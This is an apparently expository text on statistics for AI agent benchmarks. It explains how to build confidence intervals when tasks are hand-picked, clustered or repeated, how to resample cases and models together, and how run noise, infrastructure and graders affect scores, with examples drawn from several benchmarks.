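Many agent benchmarks have no such list to draw from. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 39 engineers helped write tasks, and the final 100 came from 17 of them. The benchmark's builders selected these tasks because they were difficult for current leading models. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent public problems from a programming website and later dropped one with missing results. They describe this as a census of one period rather than a random draw, and say that applying their results to a wider population is an idealisation.

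The senior-agents study also included tests based on court cases and parliamentary inquiries. For the court test, 128 cases passed the automatic checks, and Xie and colleagues used the first 120 in case order. For the parliamentary test, they used the first 120 of 132 eligible inquiries, after replacing four that were too long. This was convenient and probably harmless, but case order is not random. For instance, older cases could come first, and models may have memorized those better.

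An evaluator can resample hand-picked cases as if they were random, but the resulting interval rests on the assumption that the cases vary as a random draw from some source would. The evaluator should describe that source as well as possible in the report. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the source might be tasks that engineers like those who wrote the benchmark would write and that would be hard for models of late 2026, but it would not be software engineering in general.

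The finite population correction needs the same assumption. *Bactrainus* (2025) tested language models on 700 of the 7,405 questions in a collection. With the correction, the 95% interval extends at most 3.52 points on either side of any model's score. But the 700 questions were a fixed block from the start of the collection, which *Bactrainus* notes is not a probability sample. If the early questions were easier than the rest, every score would be too high, and the interval would not widen to account for that error.

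Such errors can be much larger than the interval. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared their results with those on DeepSWE, another benchmark of original software tasks. Four models scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE, but between 32.5% and 67.3% on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. The lowest *ExpertCrowd-SWE* score, 32.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has a task-based interval of only 3.7 points either side. Some of the 39-point gap between that model's two scores must come from the benchmarks' different grading and harnesses, but the interval does not cover a move to tasks from another team.

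I would still report a task-based interval for hand-picked cases.

### Claims about models that nobody tested

Some conclusions go beyond the models in the table. For example, "Language model agents follow a vague majority about half the time" is a claim about agents in general, so the tested models have to serve as a sample of those agents.

Claims about models beyond those tested need wider intervals. Suppose the eight models in the senior-agents study were a random draw from a population of models. Their rates of following the majority have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the standard error of the average is 16/√8, or about 5.6 points. With the larger multiplier that a sample of eight requires (2.36 instead of 1.96), the interval runs from about 35% to 62%, compared with 43% to 54% from resampling the papers. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because three of the eight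 models are versions of GPT-5.6. They followed the majority on 47%, 50% and 51% of papers, which suggests that they provide less information than three unrelated models would.

Huang's results for SWE-bench Verified show the drawback with many more entries. The 134 entries make 8,911 pairs, and a pair was a near tie if its scores were within five percentage points. The share of near ties was 0.159, and Huang computed 95% intervals for it under several assumptions about what could have been different.

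| What varies | Total width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Pairs, as if all 8,911 were independent | 0.015 |
| Tasks | 0.021 |
| Groups of tasks from the same software repository | 0.024 |
| Leaderboard entries | 0.044 |
| Leaderboard entries and repositories together | 0.048 |

Intervals for claims about future entries are roughly twice as wide as those for claims about these entries. Huang presents the wider intervals only as a sensitivity analysis, because the entries are not a random sample. Many entries may also be related, but the available records are too incomplete to tell, because 43 of the 134 entries do not name their underlying model.

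The narrowest interval in the table results from a mistake like treating records as independent. Each entry appears in 133 pairs, so an entry with an unusual score affects all 133. To see how much this matters, Huang used an artificial model with a known answer. Each entry is one of two types, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, and a pair matches if both entries have the same type. The true share of matching pairs is 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%.

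Huang then calculated the exact coverage by going through every possible number of entries of each type. With 40 entries, the nominal 95% interval that treats pairs as independent contained the true share only 30.7% of the time. With 160 entries, coverage fell to 15.7%. It fell because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entries, so the calculated standard error shrinks too quickly. It drops from 1.7 points to 0.4, while the true standard error drops only from 7.7 to 3.8. Methods that allow for shared entries had coverage of 93% to 94%. When Huang replaced the pairs with the same number of independent results, the simple interval had 95% coverage.

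### Resampling cases and models separately

If both cases and models are samples, the interval has to reflect both. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analysed a method for data of this shape, such as films and the customers who rate them. For a benchmark, it works as follows:

1. Draw as many cases as the table has, with replacement.
2. Separately, draw as many models as the table has, also with replacement.
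3. Fill a new table with the results where the chosen cases and models meet. A case drawn twice appears as two rows, and a model drawn twice as two columns.
4. Compute the pooled rate of the new table, and repeat the whole process many times.

Owen's model treats each result as an overall average plus an effect of its row, an effect of its column and leftover noise. In a complete table of n cases and M models, the variance of the pooled rate is then

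case variance / n + model variance / M + leftover variance / (nM)

Drawing single records instead divides all three variances by nM, which makes the contributions of cases and models far too small. In Owen's example of 100 million Netflix film ratings, drawing single ratings would understate the films' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 56,000, because popular films have so many ratings.

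In the invented table of 12 cases and four models, the standard deviation of the pooled rate across redraws depends on what the analyst redraws:

| What the analyst redraws | Standard deviation of the pooled rate |
|---|---|
| Single records | 7.2 points |
| Models only | 8.0 |
| Cases only | 11.1 |
| Cases and models separately | 14.2 |

The method is approximate, and Owen cites a proof by Peter McCullagh that no bootstrap can be exact for such data, even for a simple average over a complete table. In large tables, separate resampling slightly overstates the variance, mainly because it counts the leftover noise about three times, but this matters little when differences between cases and between models account for most of the variation. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) later proved that the method gives valid results in large samples. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping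 data arrays of arbitrary order*, extended the approach to data with more than two crossed factors, such as results from a benchmark that also samples its graders.

A benchmark may have hundreds of cases but only a handful of models, too few to rely on the large-sample results. Resampling four models with replacement can produce only 35 different combinations, and any given model is missing from nearly a third of the resamples. No resample can include a kind of model that was absent from the original four.

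## Choosing the case unit

The variance formulas so far assume that cases are independent. Tasks often aren't independent, because benchmark builders commonly make several from one source. For *AURA-EVAL*, a safety test for agents, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) edited 157 logs of agents using tools into 1,249 test items, about eight per log. Some items cut the same log off at different points. Others change one detail, such as how many people an action would affect or whether anyone reviews it before it takes effect. With 20 models, that makes 24,980 records.

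Clustering by item would account for agreement between models, but it would still count eight versions of one situation as eight separate pieces of evidence. If a model told to switch off the devices in a house switches off the security camera too, it will probably make the same mistake in most versions of that scenario. Shang and colleagues therefore resampled the 157 logs, keeping all the items from each log together. This did not change their main finding that all 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to do what the user asked. Every model's 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

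### A procedure for finding the unit

The case unit should be the highest level at which the builders made independent draws. It can usually be found from the benchmark's documentation:

1. List everything that two tasks might share. Common examples are a source document, a code repository, a template, a customer, a fixture (the prepared data or environment in which a task starts) and a seed example from which someone generated variants.
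2. For each of these, ask whether the builders drew it from a wider source or fixed it in advance. It helps to imagine them building the benchmark again. If they would probably have ended up with other repositories, the repositories count as drawn. If they would have kept the same subject areas, the subject areas count as fixed.
3. Take the largest grouping that the builders drew, and check that choosing one group did not affect the choice of the next.
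4. Keep everything in a group together in the analysis, including all its tasks, all the models and all their attempts.

The logs behind *AURA-EVAL* fall into five domains, including programming, finance and home devices. A new edition would presumably cover the same domains with different logs, so the case unit is the log rather than the domain.

Some groupings cross instead of nesting. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 questions, each in ten languages, so every result belongs to both a question and a language. The question is the unit because the languages are a fixed list, while the questions represent many similar ones. If the languages had also been sampled from a larger set, there would be no single highest level, and the analyst would have to resample questions and languages separately, as with cases and models.

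### How much the choice can change the interval

Miller gave an early demonstration with real results from Anthropic's models on three question-answering tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each question across languages. The table compares clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as a unit, with ordinary ones. The last column shows the within-group correlation that would produce each ratio of clustered to ordinary errors if all groups were the same size.

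| Test | Questions | Groups | Questions per group | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

For DROP, the ordinary interval is only a third as wide as it should be. For RACE-H, the correction makes little difference because the groups are small and scores on questions within a group are only weakly correlated. This correlation within groups occurs even with a single model, so it is in addition to any correlation between models.

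The invented table of 12 cases shows the two effects together. Suppose that cases 1 and 2 are two versions of one task, as are cases 3 and 4, and so on. Redrawing single cases gave the pooled rate a standard deviation of 11.1 points, and redrawing the six pairs gives 15.5. The standard deviation would be 15.7 if the two versions always had identical results, so the second version of each task adds almost no information.

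*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, from a multiple-choice test about industrial maintenance. Engineers had written 118 rules that link sensor readings to possible repairs, and a program turned these into 5,180 questions of the main type, about 44 per rule. The test involves no agents, but agent benchmarks can multiply tasks in the same way. The paper reports a correlation of 0.896 between questions from the same rule, which gives a design effect of about 40. The 5,180 questions would then be worth about 130 independent ones, and for a model that is right 75% of the time, the 95% interval would extend 7.5 points either side instead of 1.2.

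Those figures are probably too pessimistic. De Silva and colleagues also computed intervals directly from each model's accuracy on each rule. These averaged ±4.1 points, compared with ±1.3 when they ignored how the questions were grouped by rule. The 3.2-fold difference in width implies a design effect of about 10, a correlation of about 0.2 and an effective sample of about 500 questions. A correlation of 0.9 would also mean that models got nearly all the questions on a rule right or nearly all of them wrong, but only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model were entirely right or entirely wrong. The 0.896 may instead be the reliability of a rule's *average* over its 44 questions, which would be roughly 0.9 if single questions correlated at 0.2. Using it in the design-effect formula would then count the 44 questions twice.

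Even the smaller correction affects the ranking. When De Silva and colleagues rated the models by head-to-head wins and resampled questions, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked above GPT-5.4, and the two models' intervals did not overlap. When they used the rule as the unit instead, the three leading models were statistically indistinguishable. For the top two, the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.15 with questions as the unit and 0.51 with rules.

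An analyst can change the case unit without changing the score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% when every question counted equally and 75.9% when every rule counted equally. The two averages measure slightly different things, and an analyst can cluster by rule with either.

### Two views of when to cluster

The procedure above bases the case unit on how the builders obtained the tasks. Many analysts base it instead on whether results within a group are correlated. Economists have long debated the same choice, usually for people grouped by state or school. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) call the two sides design-based and model-based in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for practitioners.

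In the model-based view, a random process generated the results, and members of a group share part of the randomness. For example, pupils in one class share a teacher, so their marks are correlated. This correlation is the reason to cluster. MacKinnon and colleagues adopt this view, as does most of the literature.

In the design-based view, the population is fixed, and the randomness comes from which members the researcher sampled and which of them received a treatment. Clustering is needed if the researcher sampled or treated whole groups, but not if the researcher sampled and treated individuals separately, however similar the members of a group are.

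In a 2017 draft of *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues used a simulation to show how much ordinary and clustered standard errors can differ. They created a population of 10 million units in 100 equal groups. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They drew a random 1% of the units 10,000 times and estimated the effect each time. The ordinary standard error averaged 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error averaged 0.051, and its intervals were far too wide, containing the true effect every time.

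The clustered standard error assumes that the 100 groups are themselves a sample from many more. If the researchers had first drawn the 100 from a population of 1,000 groups, the clustered intervals would have been correct and the ordinary ones much too narrow.

The same thing can happen with a benchmark. Suppose the company that draws 60 test cases at random from last year's 200,000 support requests received nearly all of those requests from five large customers. The sample will contain about 12 requests from each. Suppose also that the agent succeeds half the time and that results for one customer correlate at 0.2. In the model-based view, the evaluator should cluster by customer because of that correlation. The design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, and the interval extends 22.6 points either side, before any allowance for having only five groups. In the design-based view, clustering is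 unnecessary because the evaluator drew the requests one by one, and another draw would have included the same five customers. The interval then extends 12.7 points either side.

The narrower interval is right if the company wants to know how the agent would have handled all of last year's requests. If it wants to know how the agent would do for new customers, the wider interval is closer to correct, because the sample is then five customers.

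The results cannot show which interval to use, because they would be the same whether or not other customers exist. The final version of the paper, by Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), makes the formal point that information about whether the sampling was clustered has to come from outside the sample. For a benchmark, it has to come from the builders. If a paper reports 300 tasks but not how many repositories or documents they came from, readers cannot choose a unit.

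Abadie and colleagues also deal with samples that contain a large share of all the groups. For the average effect of a treatment, if the sample contains a share q of the groups that exist, then

correct variance = q × (variance when every group is in the sample) + (1 − q) × (usual clustered variance)

With half of all groups in the sample, the correct variance is halfway between the ordinary and clustered variances. In an analysis of census data on 2.6 million people from every US state, the ordinary standard error for the effect of college on log earnings was 0.0012, the one clustered by state was 0.0269, and the corrected one was 0.0035. Benchmark builders can seldom use the correction formula because they rarely know how many groups exist, but it explains why clustering by a category that the benchmark covers completely makes intervals too wide.

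For most agent benchmarks, the two views lead to the same unit. Builders usually pick some repositories, documents or applications and write several tasks for each, so the tasks for each one are correlated and entered the benchmark as a group. Under both views, all models' results on a task also belong in the same unit, because those results are correlated and the evaluator drew the task once for all the models.

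### When the right level is unclear

Often the documentation is vague, or no random draw took place at all. The analyst then has to weigh two possible mistakes. MacKinnon and colleagues describe what happens when small groups nest inside larger ones, such as classes within schools:

- If the unit is too fine, the interval leaves out real correlation and is too narrow. More data makes this worse if it only adds members to the same groups.
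- If the unit is too coarse, the calculation has to estimate correlations that are really zero. The interval is then wider than necessary. With few groups, it can also be unreliable and miss the true value too often.

A coarser unit is usually safer, up to a point. In a 2015 survey, Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller recommend using the largest groups available until there are too few of them. Abadie and colleagues disagree because clustering too coarsely can make intervals needlessly wide, even in large samples. Another rule of thumb is to use whichever level gives the largest standard error. This guards better against the misleadingly small standard errors that a handful of groups can produce.

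Statistical tests for choosing the level also exist, but they can sometimes miss real correlation between the smaller groups, and the analyst will then report an interval that is too narrow. It is better to choose the unit based on how the benchmark was built, before looking at the results.

When two levels are defensible, the simplest solution is to report both. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for *CUA-SWE*, a benchmark in which agents repair software by editing its code and operating its interface. The builders often made variants of a working task within the same application, for instance by making the shapes in a selection problem more complicated. The 36 web tasks belong to nine families, and the 29 game tasks come from 12 games.

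Three models attempted each task three times. Wang and colleagues resampled first the tasks and then whole families of tasks, keeping all models' attempts at each task together and giving each task equal weight. The table shows GPT-6-Astra's percentage-point lead over the other two models in average success rate.

| Tasks | Compared with | Lead | 95% interval by task | 95% interval by family | Increase in width |
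|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | GPT-5.6-Sol | 14.8 | 3.7 to 25.9 | −1.3 to 33.3 | 56% |
| Web | Claude Fable 5 | 14.8 | 3.7 to 25.9 | 0.0 to 32.5 | 46% |
| Game | GPT-5.6-Sol | 29.9 | 17.2 to 43.7 | 15.3 to 47.2 | 20% |
| Game | Claude Fable 5 | 23.0 | 8.0 to 39.1 | 10.0 to 42.0 | 3% |

On the game tasks, the choice of unit makes little difference, and GPT-6-Astra would probably lead on other games too. On the web tasks, its lead over GPT-5.6-Sol is clear when the unit is the task but not when it is the family. Wang and colleagues found that this lead was concentrated in tasks that involve manipulating shapes on a canvas, so several of its wins may reflect one underlying skill. A new set of web applications might not test that skill. Nine families are very few for a bootstrap, so the family-level interval is only approximate.

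I would use the family-level interval as the main one here, because the builders made the variants from existing tasks. I would also print the task-level interval beside it, so readers can see whether the choice of unit matters. If the two intervals differ, the result depends on a few families.

### Signs of a wrong unit

The results can help identify related tasks that the documentation does not mention. One sign is that each model gets the same result on two near-duplicate tasks. Very easy and very hard tasks always produce some identical rows, so the fact that every model solved cases 1 to 4 in the invented table does not show whether those cases are related. Matches between tasks of medium difficulty are more informative, but they also occur by chance. If ten models each had an independent 50% chance of solving every task, two unrelated tasks would match on all ten results about once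 in 1,000. A benchmark with 50 tasks has 1,225 pairs, so about one such match would be expected by chance, and more if some models are much stronger than others. Several matches among tasks with similar wording or the same starting files are a good reason to read those tasks and, if they are versions of one another, to merge them into one case.

Clustering also widens the interval when success rates vary more between groups than chance would explain. In *DiagnosticIQ*, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across rules averaged 22 points, while chance alone would have produced about 7 if all the questions had been equally hard. Even so, whether the analyst should cluster by rule depends on where the rules came from.

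It also helps to recompute the main result with each group left out in turn, as MacKinnon and colleagues recommend. If a model's lead disappears without one repository or family of tasks, the evidence for that lead comes mostly from that group, however many tasks it contains.

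## What stored runs and fixed model versions leave out

Most evaluators run a benchmark once, save the traces and compute every interval from the saved scores. A second run of the same model on the same cases would have given somewhat different scores, and the intervals include this variation, although some papers suggest they don't. A busier server, a corrected grader or another harness might also have changed the scores, but the intervals include none of that variation.

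### How much extra attempts can help

Miller splits a model's score on a case into two parts: its long-run average score on that case, x, and the run noise of a particular attempt, with variance σ². For a pass-or-fail task, x is the chance of success and σ² is x(1 − x). If the evaluator averages K independent attempts at each of n cases, then

Var(average score) = ( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n

Var(x) is the variance between cases, and E[σ²] is the average run noise. More cases reduce both terms, while more attempts reduce only the second.

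In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12, and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so a single attempt has a total variance of 1/4, two thirds of which is run noise. The last column of the table applies the example to a benchmark with 50 cases.

| Attempts per case | Variance of a case's average | Reduction | Standard error, 50 cases |
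|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | none | 7.1 points |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 4.7 |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 2/3 | 4.1 |

Making four attempts per case instead of one halves the variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it. Using the same 200 runs to attempt 200 different cases once each would give a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 5.0.

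Repeated attempts often help less with real agents than in Miller's example. They can remove at most a fraction of the variance equal to one minus the correlation between attempts at the same case. That correlation is 1/3 in Miller's example, but its median was 0.744 in the programming tests by Zhou and colleagues. At 0.744, four attempts remove 19% of the variance and unlimited attempts remove 26%.

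### What one stored run per case already covers

Suppose an agent attempts 50 cases once each and solves 25. It might always solve half of all cases and never the rest, like the model in Ye's example, or it might have a 50% chance of solving each case. On repeated runs of the same 50 cases, the first kind of agent would always get the same score, while the second kind's score would vary with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. On new sets of 50 cases, both kinds of agent would have scores with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, which is what the usual formula gives.

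The formula works for both agents because the spread between stored scores already includes run noise, and resampling cases resamples that noise too. With one run per case, the variance of the stored scores estimates Var(x) + E[σ²], which is what the variance formula requires when K is 1. A case-clustered interval therefore covers new cases and new runs together, as long as run noise is independent between cases. It cannot show how much of the uncertainty comes from each, because the two agents above would produce the same kind of record.

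*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on planning space missions, with seven families of tasks and five test cases in each. Each of the five agents attempted every case once. The intervals come from all 3,125 ways of drawing five cases with replacement. Because the recorded runs stay fixed, the intervals "do not estimate variability across repeated agent runs", according to the paper.

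This is right in that the intervals do not isolate run noise, so they do not measure how far an agent's average would move if it attempted the same five cases again. But they already include run noise, so there is no need to add it. "Conditional on the stored traces" means that the analyst reused saved runs. The interval still allows for runs turning out differently next time.

A supplementary experiment in *AstroAgentBench* makes it possible to check this. An agent based on Qwen3.6-27B attempted five photograph-selection cases three times each, with these scores out of 100:

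| Repetition | Case 8 | Case 28 | Case 1021 | Case 1403 | Case 1506 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 54.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 43.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 34.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 34.4 | 0 | 35.6 | 0 | 34.0 |

The spread within any one row gives a standard error of 18 to 20 points for the average. Run noise alone, estimated from the variation within columns, gives a standard error of about 11 points, so it accounts for roughly a third of the total variance. Each row's standard error already includes run noise, and adding it again would raise the standard error to about 22 points. These are rough estimates from 15 runs, and one zero in the first row came from a connection failure before the agent had started.

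The paper's main intervals are probably too narrow anyway, because resampling five cases understates the variance by a fifth on average, whether or not the runs are fixed.

### Separating the two parts

An evaluator who wants to know how much comes from each source needs at least two attempts per case. The variance within cases estimates run noise. The variance between the cases' averages is too large an estimate of Var(x), because some run noise remains in each average, so the evaluator has to subtract it:

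Var(x) ≈ variance between case averages − (variance within cases)/K

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested this correction on MATH500, a set of 500 math questions. Wang treated the variances measured from 1,000 answers per question from each model as the truth, then tried to estimate them from only five answers per question. Without the correction, the typical error was about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. More questions do not help, because the leftover noise inflates the estimate by the same amount however many there are.

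Averaging several attempts also changes what a case-based interval covers. *AgentHPOBench* ran its local agents three times per task and averaged those runs before resampling tasks, but ran agents that used a company's online service only once per task. The local agents' intervals therefore include a third of the run noise, while the others include all of it. The same column thus mixes intervals for an average of three runs on new tasks with intervals for a single run.

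### How large run noise is

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured run noise directly. It tested three openly available models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, which is a word or piece of a word.) The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation of its ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

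One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% under one harness, with single runs between 31.6% and 37.0% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For a score of 34.4% on 500 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which covers variation from both new tasks and new runs. Since 1.5² is about half of 2.1², run noise makes up about half of the variance. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% under the other harness with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so run noise makes up about a quarter of its variance.

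Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate that, at their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 for a 1-point improvement. These numbers account only for variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so more runs would not show that the improvement carries over to other tasks.

Lowering the temperature does not reliably remove the need for repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1 to 1.8 points even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next token. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can change a token, which may then change everything after it. In two runs of one task at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, but one run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole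 directory and succeeded.

Temperature zero can also change what the benchmark measures. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% under the second harness at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point at both. Miller also objects on theoretical grounds. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. Run noise disappears, but Var(x), the variance of those chances across questions, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A score from one attempt per question is as uncertain as before, and repeating the attempts no longer reduces that uncertainty.

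### Why run noise matters more in comparisons

Case difficulty largely cancels when two models are compared on the same cases, but run noise does not. If both models have the same chance of success on each case, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the choice of cases adds nothing to the variance of the paired difference. The two models' run noise still adds 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

Real models are less alike, but Wang found that run noise usually exceeded case noise (the noise from the choice of questions) in comparisons of models with similar scores. On MATH500, the standard error from case noise was typically less than half of that from run noise. It was about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. At that ratio, averaging 36 attempts per task would reduce the standard error of the difference between the two models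 to about a quarter of its single-run size, but it would reduce the standard error of either model's own score much less.

The balance between run noise and case noise depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and case noise was larger at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures, as expected from Miller's argument.

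Wang also found that the total standard error was easy to predict. With one attempt per task, the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to that of a single model's score, which is about 2.2 points on 500 tasks with scores near 50%. An analyst can estimate the total from one run of each model, for the same reason that one run is enough to estimate the standard error of a single score.

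### What repeated runs on fixed tasks can answer

Vrdoljak and colleagues report three kinds of uncertainty for *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, in which each of seven models attempted every task five times. They calculate task-sampling margins from the spread of the tasks' average scores. For paired intervals, they resample tasks and recompute the difference between two models' scores. For run-to-run margins, they number each task's runs from 1 to 5, compute a benchmark score from the runs that share a number, and measure the spread of the five scores.

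The last column below checks the run-to-run margins. Each value is 1.96 times the average standard deviation within a task, divided by the square root of the total number of runs. These values tend to be too low because they are based on the average of the standard deviations instead of the variances.

| Model | Score | Task-sampling margin | Run-to-run margin | Standard deviation within a task | Run-to-run margin it implies |
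|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | ±4.7 | ±1.9 | 13.6 | ±1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | ±5.5 | ±1.5 | 7.3 | ±0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | ±3.7 | ±0.4 | 16.9 | ±1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | ±4.3 | ±1.5 | 11.0 | ±1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | ±3.3 | ±1.4 | 10.9 | ±1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | ±3.7 | ±1.4 | 13.0 | ±1.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | ±3.5 | ±1.2 | 10.1 | ±0.9 |

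Claude Fable 5.1 has the smallest run-to-run margin, although its runs on the same task varied the most. Its five benchmark scores were probably close together by luck. Vrdoljak and colleagues explain that its variability averages out across tasks, but this is true of every model, and the averaging should still leave Fable 5.1 with a margin of about 1.5 points. A standard deviation from five numbers is very imprecise, so it is safer to estimate run noise from the variation between runs of the same task, using all 100 tasks.

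The run-to-run margin measures uncertainty in what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, so it is narrower in scope than the task-sampling margin. It suits someone who wants to know whether another laboratory could reproduce a score on these 100 tasks. With enough runs it would shrink to zero, even if the model's success on these tasks were unrepresentative of its success on others.

Run-to-run intervals can be misleading in a comparison of models. The intervals for the two leading models do not overlap, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 65.4% to 69.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 62.2% to 65.2%. But the paired interval for Opus 5.5's 3.6-point lead, which accounts for how the lead might change on other tasks, runs from −1.4 to +9.7 points. Because this interval includes zero, the results do not establish that Opus 5.5 is better at software engineering in general.

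Each task's score is an average of five runs, so the task-sampling margins still include a fifth of the run-to-run variance. For Opus 5.5, a single run per task would have widened the margin from 4.7 points to about 6. Adding more runs to the five would help much less, because removing all the remaining run noise would only narrow the margin to about 4.3.

For these two models, run noise is at most about as large as the noise from the choice of tasks, whereas Wang found that run noise usually dominates comparisons. With one run each, run noise would contribute a standard error of 1.5 to 2.8 points to their difference, depending on which columns of the table are used. The choice of tasks contributes about 2.5 to 2.7 points, probably because the models have different strengths. Their task scores correlate at only 0.42, and they differ by at least 40 points on 14 tasks.

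All three kinds of interval also depend on which runs are counted. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and repeated runs that failed for technical reasons or reached the limit on steps or output. A company using an agent that runs out of steps can't discard the failure as easily. The limits affected 27 runs of Opus 5.5 and 55 of Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the 27 had counted as zeros, Opus 5.5 could have scored about three points lower, which is more than its run-to-run margin.

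### What all the stored runs have in common

Resampling can only reveal variation that differs from one stored record to another. It misses anything that all the records share:

- the conditions during the batch, such as server load, memory limits or an unannounced change to the model's online service
- the grader and its scoring rules
- the model version
- the harness

Suppose that conditions on the day shift the chance of success on every case by the same amount. The variance of the average becomes

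( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n + variance of the shift

The last term does not depend on n, so adding cases cannot reduce it. Nor can extra attempts on the same day. If the shift has a standard deviation of 2 points and the model solves half of all cases, a nominal 95% interval from one run does as follows:

| Cases | Calculated standard error | Actual standard error | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
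| 50 | 7.1 points | 7.3 points | 94% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 49% |

A 2-point shift hardly matters for a typical agent benchmark, but it would make the interval from a very large benchmark unreliable. Measuring such shifts requires running the benchmark on several occasions.

#### Machines and timing

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows how much shared conditions can affect scores. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six computing resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

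Raising the limit to three times the recommendation reduced technical failures from 5.8% to 2.1%, but success rates stayed within the noise because most of the attempts saved from technical failure would have failed anyway. Raising it further reduced technical failures by only another 1.6 points but increased success by almost 4 points. Agents could now install large software packages or run memory-intensive tests, so the looser limits had made some tasks easier.

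This effect may not cancel out when models are compared. On one statistics task, some models start by installing standard data-analysis packages and run out of memory under a strict limit, while others write the mathematics themselves and are unaffected. The size of the effect also varies between benchmarks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because its service responds more slowly when busy, but did not measure this.

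Evaluators can record and match a memory limit. Server load is harder to control, so the practical check is to repeat the benchmark on different days. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* with τ²-Retail, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They ran an agent with a fixed package of stored skills, then repeated the run unchanged three days later. The success rate changed by 0.00 points, with a 95% interval from −6.98 to +7.27.

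The difference of exactly zero is partly luck, since run noise alone could easily have produced a difference of several points. The rerun shows no sign of a shift between the two days, but it could not have ruled out a 5-point shift. Yu and colleagues conclude that they should treat differences of a few points on these tasks as run-to-run variation, regardless of their intervals. This is more caution than run noise alone justifies, because their intervals come from resampling tasks and so already include that noise. The extra caution makes sense only as protection against shifts that affect all tasks at once, and a single rerun is weak evidence about those.

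#### Graders

Vrdoljak and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit from February 2026 that found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined. An interval computed from the original scores would not have revealed these problems.

Stored traces at least allow regrading. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* caps the score of a solution that lacks an essential property and gives zero to one that breaks certain rules, such as the rule against changing the project's own tests. Without these caps and zeros, Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher and GPT-6 Astra 2.9. The ranking would have stayed the same, but the caps and zeros lowered Opus 5.5's score by about twice its run-to-run margin.

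#### Models and harnesses

A model can change while its name stays the same. *AgentHPOBench* notes that online services do not identify the exact build they are using, and that the model or the servers can change between runs. It gave agents that use these services only one run each, because repeats would have mixed ordinary run noise with changes to the service. However, a single run leaves no way to detect such a change. Repeats with recorded dates would at least let an analyst look for a shift between batches.

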